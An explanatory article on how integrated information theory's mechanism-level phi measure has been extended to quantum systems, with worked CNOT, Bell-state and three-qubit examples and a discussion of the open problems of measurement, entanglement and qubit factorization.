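# Integrated information of quantum mechanisms: extending integrated information theory to quantum systems

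## What does integrated information theory measure, and why is quantum mechanics a problem for it?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and his group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has since revised several times. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a physical system specifies for itself. In principle, the theory's mathematical procedure takes a description of any system of interacting units and determines whether the system is conscious, to what degree and in what way. The standard version covers only classical systems, whose units each have a definite state such as 0 or 1. *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) extends one step of the procedure to quantum systems such as the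 logic gates of a quantum computer.

IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain, whereas most theories go the other way. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the version that the quantum paper builds on in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the fact that experience exists and add five properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience: it exists for itself, is specific, is unitary, is definite, and has a structure. They then turn each property into a requirement on the physical substrate, where "physical" means only having cause-effect power, the ability to change other things and be changed by them. For instance, because experience is unitary, the substrate must lose some of its cause-effect power if it is cut into separate parts. In the most recent short statement of the theory, *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso,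 Hendren and Tononi (2026) keep this scheme and the theory's claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure.

IIT's definiteness requirement leads it to quantum mechanics. An experience contains what it contains, neither more nor less, so IIT allows only one set of units, described at one scale, to be its substrate. In a brain, the candidate units include whole regions, single neurons, molecules, atoms and anything finer, and the time step could be minutes or microseconds. According to IIT, consciousness exists at the scale where the system has the most cause-effect power over itself as a whole. In *Integrated information theory*, a partly sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) remark that definiteness, unlike the other properties, is not obvious from introspection, though they think it reasonable to assume. The comparison of scales depends on this axiom,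 and anyone who accepts it has to include the microphysical scale, where quantum mechanics applies, because there is no natural stopping point above it.

### Three measures named phi

Three quantities in IIT share a Greek letter and are often confused. The first is φ, mechanism integrated information. A mechanism is any subset of a system's units, in its current state, considered as a possible cause or effect. Its purview is the set of units, one step earlier or later, whose state it constrains. φ measures how much the whole mechanism constrains its purview beyond what its parts do separately.

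System integrated information, φs, applies the same idea to a whole candidate system acting on itself. IIT uses it to decide which set of units is a candidate for consciousness. Φ, or "big phi", is the total structured information of the selected system, and IIT equates it with the quantity of consciousness.

| Measure | Belongs to | How one obtains it | What IIT uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | one mechanism inside a system | cut the mechanism from its purview and measure the loss | finding the components of the causal structure |
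| φs | a candidate system | cut the system into parts and measure the loss | choosing the set of units and the scale |
| Φ | a system that has already won on φs | add up the integrated information of its mechanisms and of the overlaps between their causes and effects | the quantity of consciousness |

Albantakis and colleagues use a network of three units to illustrate the order of calculation in IIT 4.0. All three units together have a φs of 0.13, one pair has 0.17, and one member of that pair alone has 0.04. The pair has a higher φs than every set that overlaps with it, so it is the candidate substrate, which IIT calls a complex. The next step is to compute φ for the subsets inside the pair (each unit alone, and both together) and sum the results, with their overlaps, into Φ. A mechanism's φ therefore contributes to Φ but doesn't show whether the system containing the mechanism is a complex.

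Symbols vary across the IIT literature. *Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) used Φ for the irreducibility of a system, which is now written φs and which the IIT 4.0 paper calls "small phi". The definition of φs is also still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) adds a requirement that a system must leave itself some alternatives. It caps φs at −log₂ p, where p is the probability the system gives to the state it specifies, so a fully deterministic system now scores zero. The quantum paper predates that change and deals only with φ.

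### Computing φ for a classical gate

Exact calculations in IIT are feasible only for very small systems. The numbers of states, subsets and possible cuts all grow exponentially with size, so the usual example has three to six binary units (Albantakis, 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*). The running example in the quantum paper is a gate with two input bits, A and B, and two output bits, C and D. C copies A. D is the exclusive-or (XOR) of A and B, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore give the outputs 00, 01, 11 and 10. Suppose the input is AB = 10, so the output is CD = 11.

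The calculation begins with a repertoire, the probability distribution over the purview that follows from the mechanism's state alone. To compare two such distributions P and Q, IIT 4.0 uses the intrinsic difference:

ID(P, Q) = max p · log₂(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the same state, and the maximum runs over all states. The logarithm measures how far the probability of a state has moved, and the factor p in front discounts the result if the state is unlikely anyway. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. φ has the same form:

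φ = π(z|m) · log₂[π(z|m) / πθ(z|m)]

In this formula, m is the mechanism in its state, z is the purview state on which it has the greatest effect, π is the intact repertoire, and πθ is the repertoire after a cut θ. Cutting a connection means replacing what flows along it with random noise.

When the mechanism is A = 1, the only possible cut separates it from its purview entirely, because a single unit has no parts. C is certain to be 1 before the cut and has a probability of 0.5 of being 1 after it, so φ = 1 · log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. A has no effect on D alone, because the XOR of a known bit and a random bit is random. For C and D together, the state CD = 11 has probability 0.5 before the cut and 0.25 after it, so φ = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibit. IIT assigns each mechanism the purview with the highest φ, so the effect of A is on C, with φ = 1 ibit.

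Adding D to the purview halved the value, although A constrains C exactly as much as before. An ordinary information measure would have stayed at 1 bit. Barbosa and colleagues designed the measure to have this dilution. They required that it be zero only when two distributions are identical, refer to one specific state, add up when a purview grows by fully determined units, and fall by a factor of n when the purview grows by something with n equally likely outcomes. They then proved that p · log(p/q) is the only form, up to a constant, that meets these conditions. Uniqueness matters to IIT because the amount of consciousness in a system should not depend on which formula someone chooses. The proof still depends on the conditions, and Barbosa and colleagues grant that the factor 1/n might look arbitrary. They argue that because the measure must refer to one state, n equally likely alternatives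 leave that state with one nth of the causal power.

The two inputs together, AB = 10, can also be treated as a single mechanism over CD. Compared with chance, the pair specifies 2 ibits, since it raises the probability of CD = 11 from one quarter to 1. But φ counts only what depends on A and B together. Every permitted cut either puts A and B into different parts or severs both from the outputs. D therefore loses at least one of its two inputs and becomes random, because an XOR with a random input is random. The cuts that lose the least leave C following A, so the probability of CD = 11 drops from 1 to one half, and φ is 1 ibit. A supplies the other ibit on its own. (The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss per possible connection affected, which allows a fair comparison of small and large cuts, but φ is the undivided loss. Here the selected cut loses 1 ibit.) The pair also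 has a φ of 1 ibit over D alone. When purviews of different sizes tie, the quantum paper uses the larger one, on the grounds that larger purviews typically allow a larger Φ.

To measure causes, IIT works backward from a present state to the one before it. If D = 1, the earlier input was either 10 or 01, each with probability one half. By chance, each of the four possible inputs would have probability one quarter. The intrinsic difference uses only one of the two possibilities, which gives 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibit. Relative entropy, the standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, sums over both and gives 1 bit. The larger figure is appropriate for an engineer designing a channel, who can add error correction to recover the message. In IIT, a mechanism's units and connections are fixed and there is no decoder, so the uncertainty between 10 and 01 counts as a real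 loss.

### Why plain averaging fails

B = 0 has no effect on C, because no connection runs from B to C. It also has no effect on D considered alone, because a random A makes D random. We would therefore expect φ = 0 over the two outputs together. But simply averaging over the two values of A gives CD = 00 half the time and CD = 11 half the time. With that distribution, the formula assigns B 0.5 ibit for a correlation that actually comes from A, which feeds both outputs.

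Causal marginalization removes the correlation that C and D get from sharing A as a source, by replacing A with independent noise for each output. In practice, one computes the probabilities for C and D separately and multiplies them. Every output state then has probability one quarter, the same as by chance, so B's score is zero.

The gate's causes do not mirror its effects, even though applying the gate twice restores the original input. Only A and AB have irreducible effects, whereas C, D and CD all have irreducible causes. When D = 1, the inputs A and B are perfectly anticorrelated in the cause repertoire, and IIT keeps that correlation because D depended on both of them.

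Multiplying separate probabilities is valid only if the units of a system are statistically independent of one another once the complete previous state is fixed. IIT assumes this property, called conditional independence, for all classical systems. For the gate, it means that p(C, D | past) = p(C | past) · p(D | past). IIT attributes any remaining correlation to incomplete knowledge or too coarse a time step, and ignores it.

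### Where quantum systems break the assumption

A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basis states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a superposition of them. A qubit in the equal superposition |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured in this basis. Its state is still fully specified, because a measurement that distinguishes |+⟩ from |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 always gives |+⟩.

Two qubits can be entangled, which means that describing each one separately does not fully describe the pair. The standard example is the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Physicists describe one member of such a pair with a density matrix, which can represent both pure states, such as |+⟩, and mixed states, which are weighted mixtures of pure ones. For a single member of a Bell pair, the density matrix is the maximally mixed state, which has equal weight on |0⟩ and |1⟩ and is the quantum counterpart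 of uniform noise. This cannot happen with classical bits, because knowing the exact state of a pair means knowing the state of each bit.

An isolated quantum system evolves by unitary transformations, which are reversible. A unitary transformation U takes a density matrix ρ to UρU†, and applying its adjoint U† in the same way recovers ρ. One such transformation is the CNOT gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1. On inputs of definite 0s and 1s, it acts exactly like the COPY-XOR gate, so 10 becomes 11. But when the first qubit is in the state |+⟩ and the second is in |0⟩, the output is the Bell state.

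Measuring both outputs of that last case for 0 or 1 gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, the same statistics that plain averaging produced for B = 0. The correlation for B = 0 was an artefact that the analysis had to discard. In this case the input was completely specified, so the correlation cannot come from a hidden common source and belongs to the state that the gate produced. The classical recipe does not distinguish the two cases. It would multiply two maximally mixed qubits together, get uniform noise, and give a φ of zero to a mechanism that had fixed its output completely. The density matrices do differ, since an even mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩ lacks the off-diagonal entries of the Bell state, and a quantum version of φ has to use that difference.

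IIT's proponents claim that consciousness appears at the scale where cause-effect power peaks. That claim is open to doubt as long as nobody can compute cause-effect power at the quantum scale and compare it with the values at larger scales, such as the scale of neurons. The difficulty arises whether or not quantum effects matter to thought. In the quantum paper, Albantakis and colleagues take no position on whether to treat the brain classically or quantum-mechanically, and they distinguish their work from theories such as Orch OR, on which consciousness depends on a special kind of collapse of the quantum state. They argue that the brain, like everything else, is a quantum system at the finest level of description, while the contents of experience seem to track the activity of neurons, and that a general theory should be able to account for both.

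Albantakis and colleagues therefore require any quantum φ to equal the classical value when a gate that has a classical analogue acts on classical inputs. Otherwise, values from different scales would not be comparable. A 2018 quantum version of IIT by Zanardi and colleagues does not meet this condition, in part because it leaves out causal marginalization. Meeting it requires a version of the intrinsic difference for density matrices and a form of causal marginalization that discards correlations from outside the mechanism but keeps those due to entanglement. Albantakis and colleagues provide both for φ alone, in systems that have finitely many basis states (two for one qubit, four for a pair) and evolve in discrete steps. They leave φs and Φ to later work.

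## How is integrated information computed for a quantum mechanism?

The quantum calculation has the same steps as the classical one, in the same order: finding a repertoire, comparing it with chance, searching over the cuts, and then searching over the purviews. Density matrices replace probability distributions throughout, and most of the other changes are in how the repertoire is calculated.

### Effect repertoires

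Consider a few qubits that evolve under a unitary gate U. A mechanism M is some subset of them, and its state ρ_M is what remains of the system's density matrix after tracing out the others. (Tracing out a qubit is the quantum counterpart of summing a joint probability table over one variable.) To find the effect of M on a purview Z, Albantakis and colleagues put M in its state and every other qubit in the maximally mixed state, apply the gate, and trace out everything except the purview:

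ρ(Z|M) = tr_Z′ [U (ρ_M ⊗ I/2ᵏ) U†]

Here k is the number of qubits outside the mechanism, I/2ᵏ is their maximally mixed state, ⊗ combines independent parts into one state, and Z′ is everything outside the purview.

For a single-qubit purview, this matrix is the effect repertoire. In a larger purview, the noise may correlate several qubits, as noise on A correlates C and D in the COPY-XOR gate. Multiplying the qubits' separate matrices, as the classical recipe does, would remove that correlation but also any entanglement. To preserve the entanglement, Albantakis and colleagues divide the purview into the largest possible number of blocks that are not entangled with one another, and multiply the blocks' density matrices.

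A mixed state counts as unentangled across a division if it can be written as a mixture of pure states that all factor along that division. When the mechanism in the CNOT gate is B = |0⟩, with noise on A, the output is half |00⟩ and half |11⟩, and each of these factors into a state of C and a state of D. C and D are then separate blocks, both maximally mixed, and B has no effect. If the mechanism is the pair AB in the state |+0⟩, the output is the Bell state, which doesn't factor, so C and D stay in one block and the repertoire is the Bell state itself.

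### Cause repertoires

Albantakis and colleagues find causes by running the gate backward. Here the blocks are groups of the mechanism's qubits, with no entanglement between groups. For each block, they put all other qubits in the maximally mixed state, apply U†, and trace out everything except the purview. They then multiply the resulting matrices and divide the product by its trace, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

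This is the counterpart of Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which Albantakis and colleagues use for classical causes in IIT 4.0. Each output unit provides separate evidence about the past. Suppose the CNOT gate has produced |11⟩. C = |1⟩ is compatible with the inputs |10⟩ and |11⟩, and D = |1⟩ is compatible with |01⟩ and |10⟩. Only |10⟩ is compatible with both, so multiplying and normalizing gives it a weight of 1.

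The effect repertoire is a product over parts of the purview, while the cause repertoire is a product over parts of the mechanism. Classical IIT has the same asymmetry between causes and effects. It carries over to quantum mechanisms because IIT treats unentangled qubits as separate physical units, which are independent of one another given their past but not given their future.

The cause formula doesn't work for every gate. It multiplies density matrices, and the product is a valid density matrix only if the factors commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. They always commute when the purview is the whole system, and they do in all the CNOT examples below. But if a gate swaps two qubits halfway and leaves them in |0⟩ and |+⟩, a short calculation for the first input qubit alone gives two factors that don't commute, so their product is not a density matrix. To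 cover gates like this, the definition would need an extra rule, such as averaging over the orders of multiplication.

### The quantum intrinsic difference

To compare two density matrices ρ and σ, Albantakis and colleagues define the quantum intrinsic difference:

QID(ρ‖σ) = max_i p_i (log₂ p_i − Σ_j P_ij log₂ q_j)

The p_i are the eigenvalues of ρ, which act as the probabilities of its eigenvectors |i⟩. Likewise, the q_j and |j⟩ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of σ. P_ij = |⟨i|j⟩|² is the overlap between |i⟩ and |j⟩, or the probability that measuring |i⟩ gives |j⟩.

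If ρ and σ commute, they share a set of eigenvectors, so P_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, and the expression reduces to the classical ID, max p_i log₂(p_i/q_i). If they don't commute, the formula averages the logarithms of the q_j, weighted by overlap. For instance, suppose ρ is the pure state |+⟩ and σ gives |0⟩ probability 3/4 and |1⟩ probability 1/4. The state |+⟩ overlaps equally with both, so the QID is −½ log₂(3/4) − ½ log₂(1/4), or about 1.21 ibits. Quantum relative entropy uses the same formula but sums over i instead of taking the maximum, so the two are equal whenever ρ is pure.

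Chance is always the maximally mixed state, because a unitary gate leaves that state unchanged. For a purview of n qubits, every q_j is then 1/2ⁿ, and the information over chance is p(log₂ p + n), where p is the largest eigenvalue of the repertoire. The eigenvector for p is the effect (or cause) that the mechanism selects. When several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, the mechanism selects the whole subspace they span. For D = 1, where the classical analysis found a tie between the inputs 10 and 01, the quantum analysis gives one answer, the subspace spanned by |10⟩ and |01⟩, which also contains entangled states.

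φ is the same expression evaluated at the selected eigenvector, with the repertoire after a cut in the place of σ. The permitted cuts are the classical ones, and a purview qubit that loses all its inputs becomes maximally mixed. A cut may run through an entangled block, in which case the entanglement it destroys counts towards φ. As before, φ is the loss across the minimum partition, and the mechanism keeps the purview with the highest φ.

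### The Bell state by hand

For the CNOT gate with the input |+0⟩, the repertoire of AB over CD is the Bell state. This state is pure, so p = 1 and the information over chance is 1 · (0 + 2) = 2 ibits. The next step is to find what remains after each cut.

- If only A stays connected to CD, B is noise, which is the same as an even mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩. The gate leaves |++⟩ alone and turns |+−⟩ into |−−⟩. The output is half |++⟩ and half |−−⟩. This is unentangled, so C and D are separate blocks, and their product is I/4, the maximally mixed state of two qubits.
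- If only B stays connected, the output is half |00⟩ and half |11⟩, which again reduces to I/4.
- Every other cut leaves each output qubit with one input qubit or none. Each output is then maximally mixed on its own, and the product is I/4.

Every cut therefore loses the full 2 ibits. The minimum partition is the complete cut, because it severs the most possible connections (four) and so has the smallest loss per connection. This gives φ = 2 ibits for the pair. The pair specifies nothing over C or D alone. Neither A nor B specifies anything as a mechanism on its own, since its repertoire over CD is already I/4. The cause side gives the same values. The Bell state is one block, U† turns it back into |+0⟩, and φ is 2 ibits for CD and zero for each output qubit.

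The division into blocks affects the result in this example. Albantakis and colleagues do not report the calculation without it, so the figures here come from a separate calculation with their definitions. Without the blocks, the cut that keeps only A connected would leave half |++⟩ and half |−−⟩. The Bell state can also be written as (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2, so it overlaps equally with both, and the loss would be 1 ibit instead of 2. The cut that keeps only B connected would also lose 1 ibit. Each of these cuts severs two connections, so both would tie with the complete cut at half an ibit per connection, and φ would depend on how one breaks the tie. A and B would also receive 0.5 ibit each for a correlation that neither produces alone.

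However, the rule for blocks is all-or-nothing, and this makes φ jump. Suppose the first qubit has lost part of its coherence, so that its state is (I + εX)/2, where X is the matrix that exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩ and ε runs from 0 to 1. The second qubit is still |0⟩. For any ε above zero, the outputs are entangled, and the repertoire keeps all of their correlation, including the part that an ordinary mixture would have. The definitions then give φ = ½(1 + ε) · log₂(2 + 2ε) for the pair, which is 2 ibits at ε = 1 and approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 the outputs are no longer entangled, and φ is zero. An arbitrarily small amount of coherence therefore raises φ from zero to about half an ibit, which seems hard to justify for a measure that is meant to track how much a mechanism constrains its purview.

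### Other inputs to the CNOT gate

Albantakis and colleagues applied the procedure to four more input states. The table leaves out the brackets around states and gives φ in ibits. "A → C" means that A has an irreducible effect on C, and "C ← A" means that C has an irreducible cause in A. Some of the individual values come from applying the definitions directly.

| Input AB | Output CD | Effects | Causes |
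|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | A → C: 1; AB → CD: 1 | C ← A: 1; D ← AB: 0.5; CD ← AB: 1 |
| −+ | −+ | B → D: 1; AB → CD: 1 | D ← B: 1; C ← AB: 0.5; CD ← AB: 1 |
| +0 | Bell state | AB → CD: 2 | CD ← AB: 2 |
| 0+ | 0+ | A → C: 1; B → D: 1 | C ← A: 1; D ← B: 1 |
| Even mixture of 00 and 11 | Even mixture of 00 and 10 | AB → D: 1 | D ← AB: 0.5 |

The first row reproduces the classical values, as the quantum measure was meant to do.

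With the input |−+⟩, the two qubits exchange roles. This state is (|00⟩ + |01⟩ − |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2. The CNOT gate swaps the last two terms, which have the same sign, so the state is unchanged, with C in |−⟩ and D in |+⟩. (The paper's text gives |+⟩ for C, apparently a misprint.) Flipping the second qubit leaves |+⟩ unchanged but reverses the sign of |−⟩, and this sign change switches the first qubit between |+⟩ and |−⟩. In this basis, D is a copy of B, and C is the XOR of the two inputs. According to the analysis, which qubit controls the other depends on the state, although circuit diagrams of the CNOT gate label A as the control.

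The gate also leaves the input |0+⟩ unchanged, but here the qubits do not appear to interact. A determines C, and B determines D. Separating A and C from B and D loses nothing, so the pair has a φ of zero.

When the Bell state enters the gate, the pair again has a φ of 2 ibits. When the input is an even mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩, the pair's φ is only 1 ibit, because A and B together fix D as |0⟩ but leave C random. On the cause side, D = |0⟩ selects the subspace spanned by |00⟩ and |11⟩, which gives a φ of 0.5 ibit.

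IIT evaluates a system in one particular state, so it does not apply to a mixture that only expresses ignorance of which state the system is in. A mixture can also describe two qubits that are entangled with a third, so Albantakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with a third qubit on which the gate does not act. The pair keeps its cause and effect, and new causes and effects appear that span all three qubits. The paper does not settle whether a system in a mixed state could be conscious.

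### Two kinds of three-qubit entanglement

The procedure can also describe the internal structure of a state. For this purpose, Albantakis and colleagues replace the gate with the identity map, which changes nothing, so that causes and effects coincide. Three qubits in definite 0s and 1s then have three separate constraints, one for each qubit. Two entangled states give very different results:

GHZ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

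W = (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3

The GHZ state has a single constraint, on all three qubits together, while the W state has constraints on all three, on each pair and on each single qubit. They differ because tracing out one qubit of a GHZ state leaves the other two in an even mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩, which is unentangled and reduces to I/4. Tracing out one qubit of a W state leaves the other two entangled, in a mixture of (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 with probability 2/3 and |00⟩ with probability 1/3.

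A hand calculation from the definitions gives a φ of 3 ibits for the full triple in both cases. The W state adds about 0.94 ibit for each pair and 0.28 for each single qubit. A measure of the whole alone would be the same for both states, which supports the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that evaluating every subset reveals structure that a holistic description misses. But nothing interacts under the identity map. Albantakis and colleagues call the results constraints of the state on itself, and accept that entanglement can contribute to a cause-effect structure without any causal interaction. This is a notable extension of integrated information theory, which defines existence as the power to make and take a difference.

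### How the 2018 version differs

In *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) had already translated the previous version of the theory, IIT 3.0, into quantum terms and defined Φ for whole networks. They were interested in quantum information processing and phases of matter, and said explicitly that they were not trying to account for quantum features of consciousness. They also stressed that theirs was one of several possible translations.

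They compute ρ(Z|M) in the same way but, because entanglement is essential to quantum theory, they then drop conditional independence and, with it, causal marginalization. Correlations due to outside noise therefore stay in the repertoire. For the CNOT gate with the input |+0⟩, their definitions give a φ of ½ to the pair and ½ to each input qubit alone (again a separate calculation). With the classical input |10⟩, they give B ½ for the correlation that A produces.

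Zanardi and colleagues also measure differences by trace distance, the largest gap in probability that any measurement could reveal between two states. Albantakis and colleagues object that this quantity is relevant to an experimenter rather than to the mechanism. Trace distance also grows differently with size than the QID does. Compared with chance, it is ½ for one fully determined qubit and ¾ for two, whereas the QID is 1 and 2 ibits. Because of this difference and the missing causal marginalization, the 2018 values do not match the classical ones.

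The older version has some advantages. Its φ varies continuously when the repertoires do, so it has no jump at ε = 0. Its Φ is also the same for a gate and its reverse, unlike the 2023 version, which is not symmetric in time.

Zanardi and colleagues showed that a typical random unitary gate on a large network leaves any small purview so entangled with the rest that it is almost maximally mixed. The information that any mechanism specifies about such a purview shrinks exponentially with the network's size. This result should carry over to the newer measure, since both measures start from the same matrix. Strong entanglement can therefore reduce φ for small purviews, although it raised φ for the Bell pair.

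### Limits of the computation

The published Python code handles unitary gates on two and three qubits. The number of subsets and cuts grows rapidly with system size, as it does for classical systems. The density matrices also grow, with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns for n qubits.

The quantum version has a further obstacle, because dividing a purview into blocks requires knowing which of its qubits are entangled. Partial traces show this for pure states, but mixed states arise routinely because every qubit outside the mechanism starts as noise. By the Peres–Horodecki criterion, two qubits are entangled exactly when transposing one qubit's part of their density matrix gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. In larger systems, a negative eigenvalue still proves entanglement, but some entangled states don't produce one. Detecting entanglement among many qubits in a mixed state is an active research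 problem. A program that missed some entanglement would split a block that should stay whole and discard correlations that the measure is supposed to count.

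## Why does a value for a gate not settle whether a whole system is conscious?

Judging whether a system is conscious under IIT requires finding the set of units with the highest φs across all scales, then working out that set's full cause-effect structure. "Integrated information of quantum mechanisms" does neither. Its φ values also aren't quite the ones that go into Φ. Those belong to distinctions, which are mechanisms whose current state has both an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect. A distinction's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values. For ease of demonstration, the paper instead takes effects from the state before the gate and causes from the state after it.

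### One gate with two verdicts

The COPY-XOR gate shows how much φ and φs can differ. A gate becomes a system that acts on itself only when its outputs feed back into its inputs, and there are two ways to connect them. If C becomes the next A and D becomes the next B, A keeps copying itself regardless of B. Cutting the connection from B to A then loses nothing, so φs is zero. If instead D becomes the next A and C becomes the next B, each unit depends on the other and every cut loses something.

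Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, includes both networks in a table of two-unit systems. Under the 2023 definition, the cause side of φs averages 0 for the straight wiring and 2 ibits for the crossed wiring, and a hand calculation gives the same figures for the effect side. Under the 2025 revision, both networks score zero because both are deterministic. The gate's φ values are the same in both networks because they depend only on how the outputs follow from the inputs.

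In idealized classical networks, it is possible to identify a complex. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings of binary units in which each unit takes the XOR of itself and its two clockwise neighbours. For every ring of eight or more units whose size is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proves that the whole ring has a higher φs than any smaller set of its units, in every state. Φ in the all-ones state also grows with ring size. The proof assistant Lean has checked both results. They use the 2023 definitions. The comparison is between sets of the same units, so the question of scale remains open.

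No comparable result for a quantum system seems to have appeared since 2023. The nearest is in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023, revised 2026), where McQueen, Durham and Müller calculate a Φ of 4 for two units that swap states at every step. They want to put such a pair into superposition, but their calculation is classical, and they point out that classical IIT does not specify what happens in a superposition. *More on quantum measuring systems and the holographic principle* (2024) applies IIT's concepts to a coarse-grained stochastic system, so it also uses ordinary transition probabilities. *Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) mentions calculating Φ for a small quantum computer as future work.

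### Do qubits last long enough to be units?

The two wirings differ only in which output counts as the later state of which input. Albantakis and colleagues don't specify this in the gate analysis, where C and D can be A and B at a later time but don't have to be. Calculating φs requires specifying it, because φs measures what a set of units does to itself.

It is usually obvious that a neuron or transistor keeps its causal identity from one update to the next. Each one stays where it is, has at least two possible states, and receives signals that depend on what it did earlier. Classical IIT assumes this kind of persistence and requires feedback for φs to be above zero. Albantakis and colleagues doubt that a qubit can be treated as a variable that persists in this way.

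Entanglement gives a concrete reason to doubt that a gate's value settles whether a whole system is conscious. The paper's effect repertoires treat an entangled block as an indivisible unit, so when the CNOT gate turns |+0⟩ into a Bell state, the input has two units and the output has one. It is hard to say what it would mean for a set of units that changes in this way to have an effect on itself, or where to cut it.

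### Systems entangled with their surroundings

Classical IIT holds everything outside the system fixed in its current state. But a qubit that is entangled with its surroundings has only a mixed state of its own, and Albantakis and colleagues consider it an open question whether a mixed state can satisfy IIT's information postulate, which requires a substrate to have specific cause-effect power. This problem arises in ordinary cases too, since any system that interacts with its environment tends to become entangled with it. One could enlarge the system until its state is pure, but the system being assessed for consciousness might then include parts of its surroundings, such as the air in the room.

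Another difficulty is that a part of a system that evolves unitarily need not evolve unitarily itself. If the first qubit of a CNOT gate is fixed at |+⟩, the second goes from |0⟩ to the maximally mixed state, and no unitary transformation can turn a pure state into a mixed one. The rule for finding causes, which runs the gate backward, therefore does not apply to the second qubit alone. Albantakis and colleagues justify holding the surroundings fixed by citing the no-communication theorem, by which a unitary operation on one system leaves the density matrix of everything else unchanged, but the theorem does not guarantee that a part evolves unitarily.

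### Measurement

Measurement is the most important process that isn't unitary. The analysis can handle its effects because the outcome is unknown before the measurement, so the effect repertoire is a mixture of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is harder to work back to the cause after one outcome has occurred.

Suppose someone measures a qubit for 0 or 1 and gets 0. The qubit is now in the state |0⟩, but before the measurement it could have been in |0⟩, |+⟩, |−⟩, or any of infinitely many other states. The result rules out only |1⟩. A classical AND gate also loses information, but Bayes' rule works for it because the possible inputs form a definite list. If the output is 0, the input was 00, 01 or 10, with probability one third each. There is no such list for the measured qubit, because its state doesn't show which basis it came from.

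The amount of information depends on which alternative causes are listed. If the alternatives are |0⟩ and |1⟩, the result 0 identifies |0⟩ with certainty, giving 1 ibit. If they are |+⟩ and |−⟩, both are equally likely to give 0, so the result carries no information about its cause. Giving equal weight to every pure state yields a density matrix with eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3, or about 0.28 ibit. Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for obtaining the distribution of causes, and they say the earlier quantum versions of IIT have the same gap.

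They also think the right answer depends on what a measurement is. On spontaneous collapse theories, in which the quantum state really jumps to one outcome at random, the state after a measurement specifies almost nothing about its cause. On a deterministic hidden-variable theory, in which unobserved properties fix the outcome in advance, it might specify a lot. IIT takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, so very low cause information would make quantum systems poor substrates for consciousness, even if their effect information were high. That would suit IIT's proponents, who expect integrated information to be highest at a larger scale.

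No-collapse interpretations avoid the problem by denying that a single outcome occurs. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universal quantum state always evolves unitarily, and outcomes are branches of it. The backward rule then always applies to the whole state. But the entities that IIT would identify are subsets of the universal state, and none of them would belong to a single branch. In the Bell state, for example, the only constraint is on both qubits together, and it spans the 00 and 11 branches. A person who has read a measuring device experiences one result, so a theory of that experience seems to need an entity within one branch.

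Albantakis and colleagues see no principled reason to apply the measures inside a branch, and they say that decoherence, the process by which branches stop interfering with one another, doesn't provide one. A many-worlds theorist could reply that IIT allows macroscopic units and that branches are macroscopic structures. The reply is worth pursuing, but IIT builds macroscopic units by grouping smaller units and their states, so it would need a further rule to select one component of a superposition and discard the rest.

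### The choice of qubits

All the quantum calculations start from a given division of the system into qubits, and the mathematics allows infinitely many others. For example, whether the bits agree and whether the sign is plus are two yes-or-no properties that together distinguish the four Bell states, (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2. Formally, these two properties are as good a pair of qubits as the original pair.

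The state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is maximally entangled in terms of the original qubits. In terms of the new qubits, it is an unentangled state with one qubit in "agree" and the other in "plus". Under the identity map, the definitions of φ give 2 ibits to the original pair as a whole and none to its members, but 1 ibit to each new qubit and none to the new pair. The physical state and its evolution are the same in both descriptions.

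Physicists call this the quantum factorization problem. Albantakis and colleagues regard it as serious but set it aside, noting that the QID does not depend on the basis, although φ depends on the division. In a laboratory, the natural qubits are the ones the equipment can address separately, but that choice depends on the experimenter's controls, and IIT is supposed to describe a system from its own perspective. The theory's usual rule is to choose the description with the most cause-effect power. Here that would mean searching a continuous infinity of divisions, and some of the chosen divisions might look nothing like the objects we recognize.

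### From quantum circuits to neurons

Testing whether φs is higher at the scale of neurons than at the quantum scale would require describing the same piece of brain at both scales and comparing the values. The 2023 paper provides a common unit for φ but no way to derive one description from the other.

A large part of the difficulty is that unitary gates are reversible, so they never map different inputs to the same output, as a neuron or an AND gate does. A quantum circuit can still compute AND using an extra qubit called an ancilla. The standard construction is the Toffoli gate, which flips its third qubit when the first two are both 1. If the third qubit, the ancilla, starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two.

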